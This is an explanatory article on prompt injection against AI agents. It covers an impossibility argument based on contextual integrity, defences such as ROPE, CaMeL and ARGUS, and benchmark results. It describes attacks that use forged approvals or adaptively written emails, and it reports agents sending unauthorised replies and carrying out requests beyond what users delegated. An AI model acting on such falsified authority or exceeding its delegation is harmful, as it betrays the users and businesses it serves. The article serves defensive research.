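A host can store approved versions, show changes to the user and withhold a tool from the model, which is a good reason to make it responsible for pinning. Frameworks could still supply the comparison by default, so that each developer doesn't have to write it. The delay would be negligible because there is only one fetch per session to check.

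## Whether any check can tell an attack from a legitimate request

Suppose an online shop's support agent, which can issue refunds, receives an email saying that a manager has approved a $180 refund for a late delivery. The agent should pay if a manager did approve it, but the same email is an attack if the customer made up the approval, and the agent can't tell from the text which is true.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from cases like this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They criticise defences that try to separate instructions from data, because the refund email can succeed with a false statement of fact and no instruction. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can tell from a command's text whether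 its source was authenticated.

### Contextual integrity

The argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. The same test results may go to a patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

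| Parameter | Meaning for an agent | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The customer, or a manager whose decision the customer is passing on |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The holder of the account that receives the $180 |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | The shop, and the real customer if someone else is using their name |
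| Information type | What action or transfer the request is for | A refund of a certain amount on a certain order |
| Transmission principle | The authority that permits the action | The manager's approval, under the shop's refund policy |

The agent has to identify these five values and then judge whether the action is legitimate. An invented approval gives the agent a false transmission principle, but an email can also mislead an agent that has identified all five values correctly. In one of the paper's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack that works by appealing to the user's interests.

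### The impossibility argument

The argument needs three premises. First, an outsider can falsify any parameter whose value would make the action appropriate if true. Second, when the agent decides, it has no evidence that separates the false value from a true one. Third, a policy can depend only on what the agent has observed. An agent whose policy is to pay on the refund email will therefore also pay the forger, and one whose policy is to refuse will turn away some honest customers.

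The paper's appendix states this as a theorem. Take two states of the world, w⁺, in which the manager approved the refund, and w⁻, in which the customer invented the approval. Both give the agent the same observation. If the policy pays with probability p after that observation, it does so in both states:

P(pays in w⁻) + P(refuses in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. If the agent always responds the same way, one of the errors is certain. Responding at random only shifts probability from one error to the other. For example, an agent that pays 30% of the time pays 30% of the forgers and refuses 70% of the honest customers.

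The proof is sound, so the theorem's conclusion depends on whether such pairs of states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not establish that they exist in every deployment. Their informal argument for such pairs is that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, and each way of verifying a claim covers only some of them. This is convincing for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in a mailbox, but much less so for an agent that only looks up orders and refunds late ones.

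The theorem also doesn't account for how often each error occurs or what it costs. Suppose one refund email in 100 is forged, and each wrongly refused customer costs the shop $6 in staff time. Over 100 emails, paying every $180 claim loses $180, while refusing every claim costs $594. The shop should pay, at least until forgers notice and send more emails. If the claims were for $5,000 each, refusing them all would be better, because it would still cost $594 while paying would lose $5,000.

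### Checking the claim through another channel

The shop could have the agent look up the order in a refund system where only a logged-in manager can record an approval. The agent would find a record if the approval is genuine and none if the customer invented it. The theorem then doesn't apply to this pair of states, because it assumes the agent has no evidence that distinguishes them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, asking the user and checking external records as ways to resolve the doubt.

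The attacker must not be able to write to the channel, which rules out asking the sender to confirm. Some honest customers will still lose out, for example when a manager approves a refund by phone and forgets to record it. But the shop can fix that by changing its own procedures.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this kind of verification. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. Each source must be the request itself, a sender whom the request names and the platform has authenticated, or a protected field in the user's own records. Ordinary code then blocks a call if the value of a sensitive argument doesn't appear in a permitted source.

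On AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks against ROPE succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time across four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks under ROPE, 46.7% with no defence, and 18.3% under DRIFT, the best of the other strict defences. Better evidence therefore reduced both kinds of error compared with DRIFT. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an agent whose evidence is fixed.

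The guarantee covers only where a value came from. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an injection may still influence which permitted value the agent picks, or prompt an inappropriate action that uses one. ROPE also rejects a correctly calculated value if it appears in no permitted source. It assumes that tools and their descriptors are trustworthy, and it is not designed to stop an agent's reply from misleading the user, so poisoned suggestions are outside its scope.

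Sometimes no record can show whether a request is legitimate. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) favour defences in the surrounding software, but they concede that even a theoretically perfect model could not resolve every ambiguity without a person. In one of their examples, which resembles the support ticket, outside text tells a coding agent to install a malicious package that looks relevant to its task. People also follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without verifying it, and whether the agent should do the same may depend on the user or the company's policy.

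### Nearly identical emails

To test whether current defences can recognise false context, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 paired scenarios for an email assistant. Each pair contains two nearly identical business emails. The first falsely claims or implies that the assistant already has authority to reply, but the user has asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should send nothing. The second replaces that claim with a neutral invitation to reply, and the user has asked the assistant to send replies.

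Two detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails, where 0.5 is chance. The emails were a slightly unfair test of one of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2. According to its documentation, it focuses solely on explicit jailbreaking techniques, and the researchers had deliberately kept such wording out of the emails. The low scores show that the detector doesn't cover this kind of attack, much as the patterns used by tool-description scanners didn't cover reworded demands.

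A model with SecAlign training, which is meant to make models ignore injected instructions, sent unauthorised replies in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training may make agents both less secure and less useful. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many routes of injection, however, SecAlign training was the only defence in the extended tests that measurably improved security. The benchmarks use different attacks, so the training may well help against some and backfire on others.

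A detector that reads only the email has almost no way to tell the two versions in a pair apart. The assistant also has the user's request, which differs between the versions, so these pairs are not quite indistinguishable in the theorem's sense. An assistant that kept to the request could handle every pair correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly did so with the misleading emails, sending an unauthorised reply only 0.67% of the time.

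### Emails adapted to the context

The rate was much higher when an automated attacker could adapt the emails to the assistant and its context. The researchers tested this on 150 of the scenarios, in which the user's request still did not authorise sending anything. The assistant running on Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply in 145 of them. The researchers then tried the most effective emails on three other models without adapting them further.

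| Model | Original emails | Adapted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The two figures for Sonnet 4.6 are not strictly comparable, because the attacker had up to 45 attempts at each scenario and needed only one success. However, the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the rise. All four models predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

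The assistant's standing instructions matter more for interpreting the result. They told it to send emails itself when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which removed the simplest trusted way to confirm a request. The researchers attribute the successes to a lack of verifiable provenance, since the assistant accepted an outsider's false claims about the user's wishes as the user's own. Software that labels data by source would have recorded that the whole email came from outside. The 96.7% is strong evidence against relying on a model's reading of an email, but it also supports tracking provenance.

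Emails that used persuasion but invented no authorisation rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the researchers treat this as qualitative because the automated attacker often broke the rule against claiming consent.

Many defences have performed worse under adaptive testing than originally reported, including most of the twelve that Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) examined in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

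Agents also make errors of this kind without an attacker, and some are easy to reduce. In 100 email threads, a colleague asked the assistant for one thing it was allowed to do and one message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. In 300 other scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7.0% after it had seen a record of earlier, ordinary requests. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which still carried out about 24% each.

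*Capable but Careless* (2026) found something similar in agents that operate computers. Prompts based on contextual integrity cut leaks of private information by 33 to 36 percentage points and raised the task completion rate by 16 to 23 points. One of these prompts had the agent list the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. Present agents are evidently some way from the limit described by the theorem, since an agent at that limit could not reduce both errors without new evidence.

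### Forbidding the action instead

People who favour isolation reply that a system can forbid an action without recognising the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL and FIDES enforce such rules in code. A rule that no email can trigger a refund holds however the email is worded and whether the approval in it is genuine or invented.

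This is consistent with the theorem, since it amounts to setting p to zero, which stops every forger but also refuses every honest customer. *Design Patterns* openly accepts this tradeoff and proposes agents that deliberately can't perform arbitrary tasks, on the grounds that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. David C writes that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also relays a rule from a discussion involving Simon Willison that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a customer's email, the support agent could then request a refund, as the customer could, but not approve one.

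A milder approach limits the damage an attack can do, without deciding whether a message is an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that detecting a fully developed attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software caps the refund amount. ChatGPT has a comparable safeguard for secrets, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

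The case for isolation is strong for large payments and secrets, because a payment delayed by mistake can go out the next day, but nobody can take back a leaked password.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that stricter rules block legitimate requests along with attacks, which is one of the two errors their argument predicts. They hold that a fully autonomous agent will always face this trade-off, though they don't regard defences as futile. People use agents partly to act on what others write, for example by confirming a meeting or following a colleague's instructions.

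The benchmarks that suggested isolation barely reduces an agent's usefulness contain little of that work. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise earlier benchmarks for lacking helpful instructions from third parties, which means a defence can block all such instructions without failing more tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on tasks that depend on outside text. They found that many defences do well on older benchmarks by suppressing that text but fail when a task needs it.

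CaMeL's result on AgentDyn is the extreme case, with no successful attacks and no completed tasks. That result may overstate how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each environment. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn for that reason. Restrictions do not guarantee security either. In *INFUSE*, neither a control modelled on CaMeL nor the policy system Progent measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. *INFUSE* limits these findings to its own adaptations of the two systems.

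Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, offer partial evidence that an agent can act on outside text without giving up so much. Their software traces the evidence behind each proposed action and allows the action only if harmless evidence supports it and it stays within the user's original task. They tested it on requests such as "pay my latest electricity bill", in which the agent has to read the bill to learn the amount. Attack success fell from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. The method depends on the injected demand being out of place among the other evidence, and in the shop's case the email may be the only evidence.

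### A matching hash, a valid schema and a correct label

The argument applies differently to pinning, schema validation and taint labels. With pinning, a matching hash for the shop's `issue_refund` descriptor does not show whether the customer's claim is true, because the email is not part of the descriptor.

The person who approves a tool descriptor can have the same trouble as the agent in telling an attack from a legitimate request. A description might tell a shop's agent to send each order's details to an outside company for fraud screening. That could be an ordinary business arrangement or theft, and the description's hash would be the same in either case. The reviewer would need information beyond the text, such as the shop's contracts, to tell which it is.

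Schema validation could reduce the email to an order number, an amount and a field called `approved` with the value `true`. This would remove any persuasive story about an important client, but the field passes validation whether or not a manager approved anything, so the agent still has to trust the claim or verify it.

A source label is more useful here because it identifies the sender. If the claim of approval is labeled {customer email}, the software can tell that it didn't come from a manager, and a policy can require a record from the refund system. But the label doesn't show whether the claim is true, and a policy can't reject everything from outside, because legitimate tasks often need outside details, like the supplier's address in the earlier example.

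Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested in *Influence Is Not Authority* whether a guardrail can distinguish such legitimate reliance on outside data from an attack. The guardrail estimates how much outside text influenced an action, a looser measure than a label. In 24 matched cases, they moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and left the action and the user's authorisation unchanged. The estimate shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and on average it shifted further than when they replaced the action with an unauthorised one. In a separate test, a monitor that examines influential text reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

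Even the label {refund system} shows only that someone with a manager's login recorded the approval. The label would be the same if the customer had got that approval by lying to the manager about the delivery.
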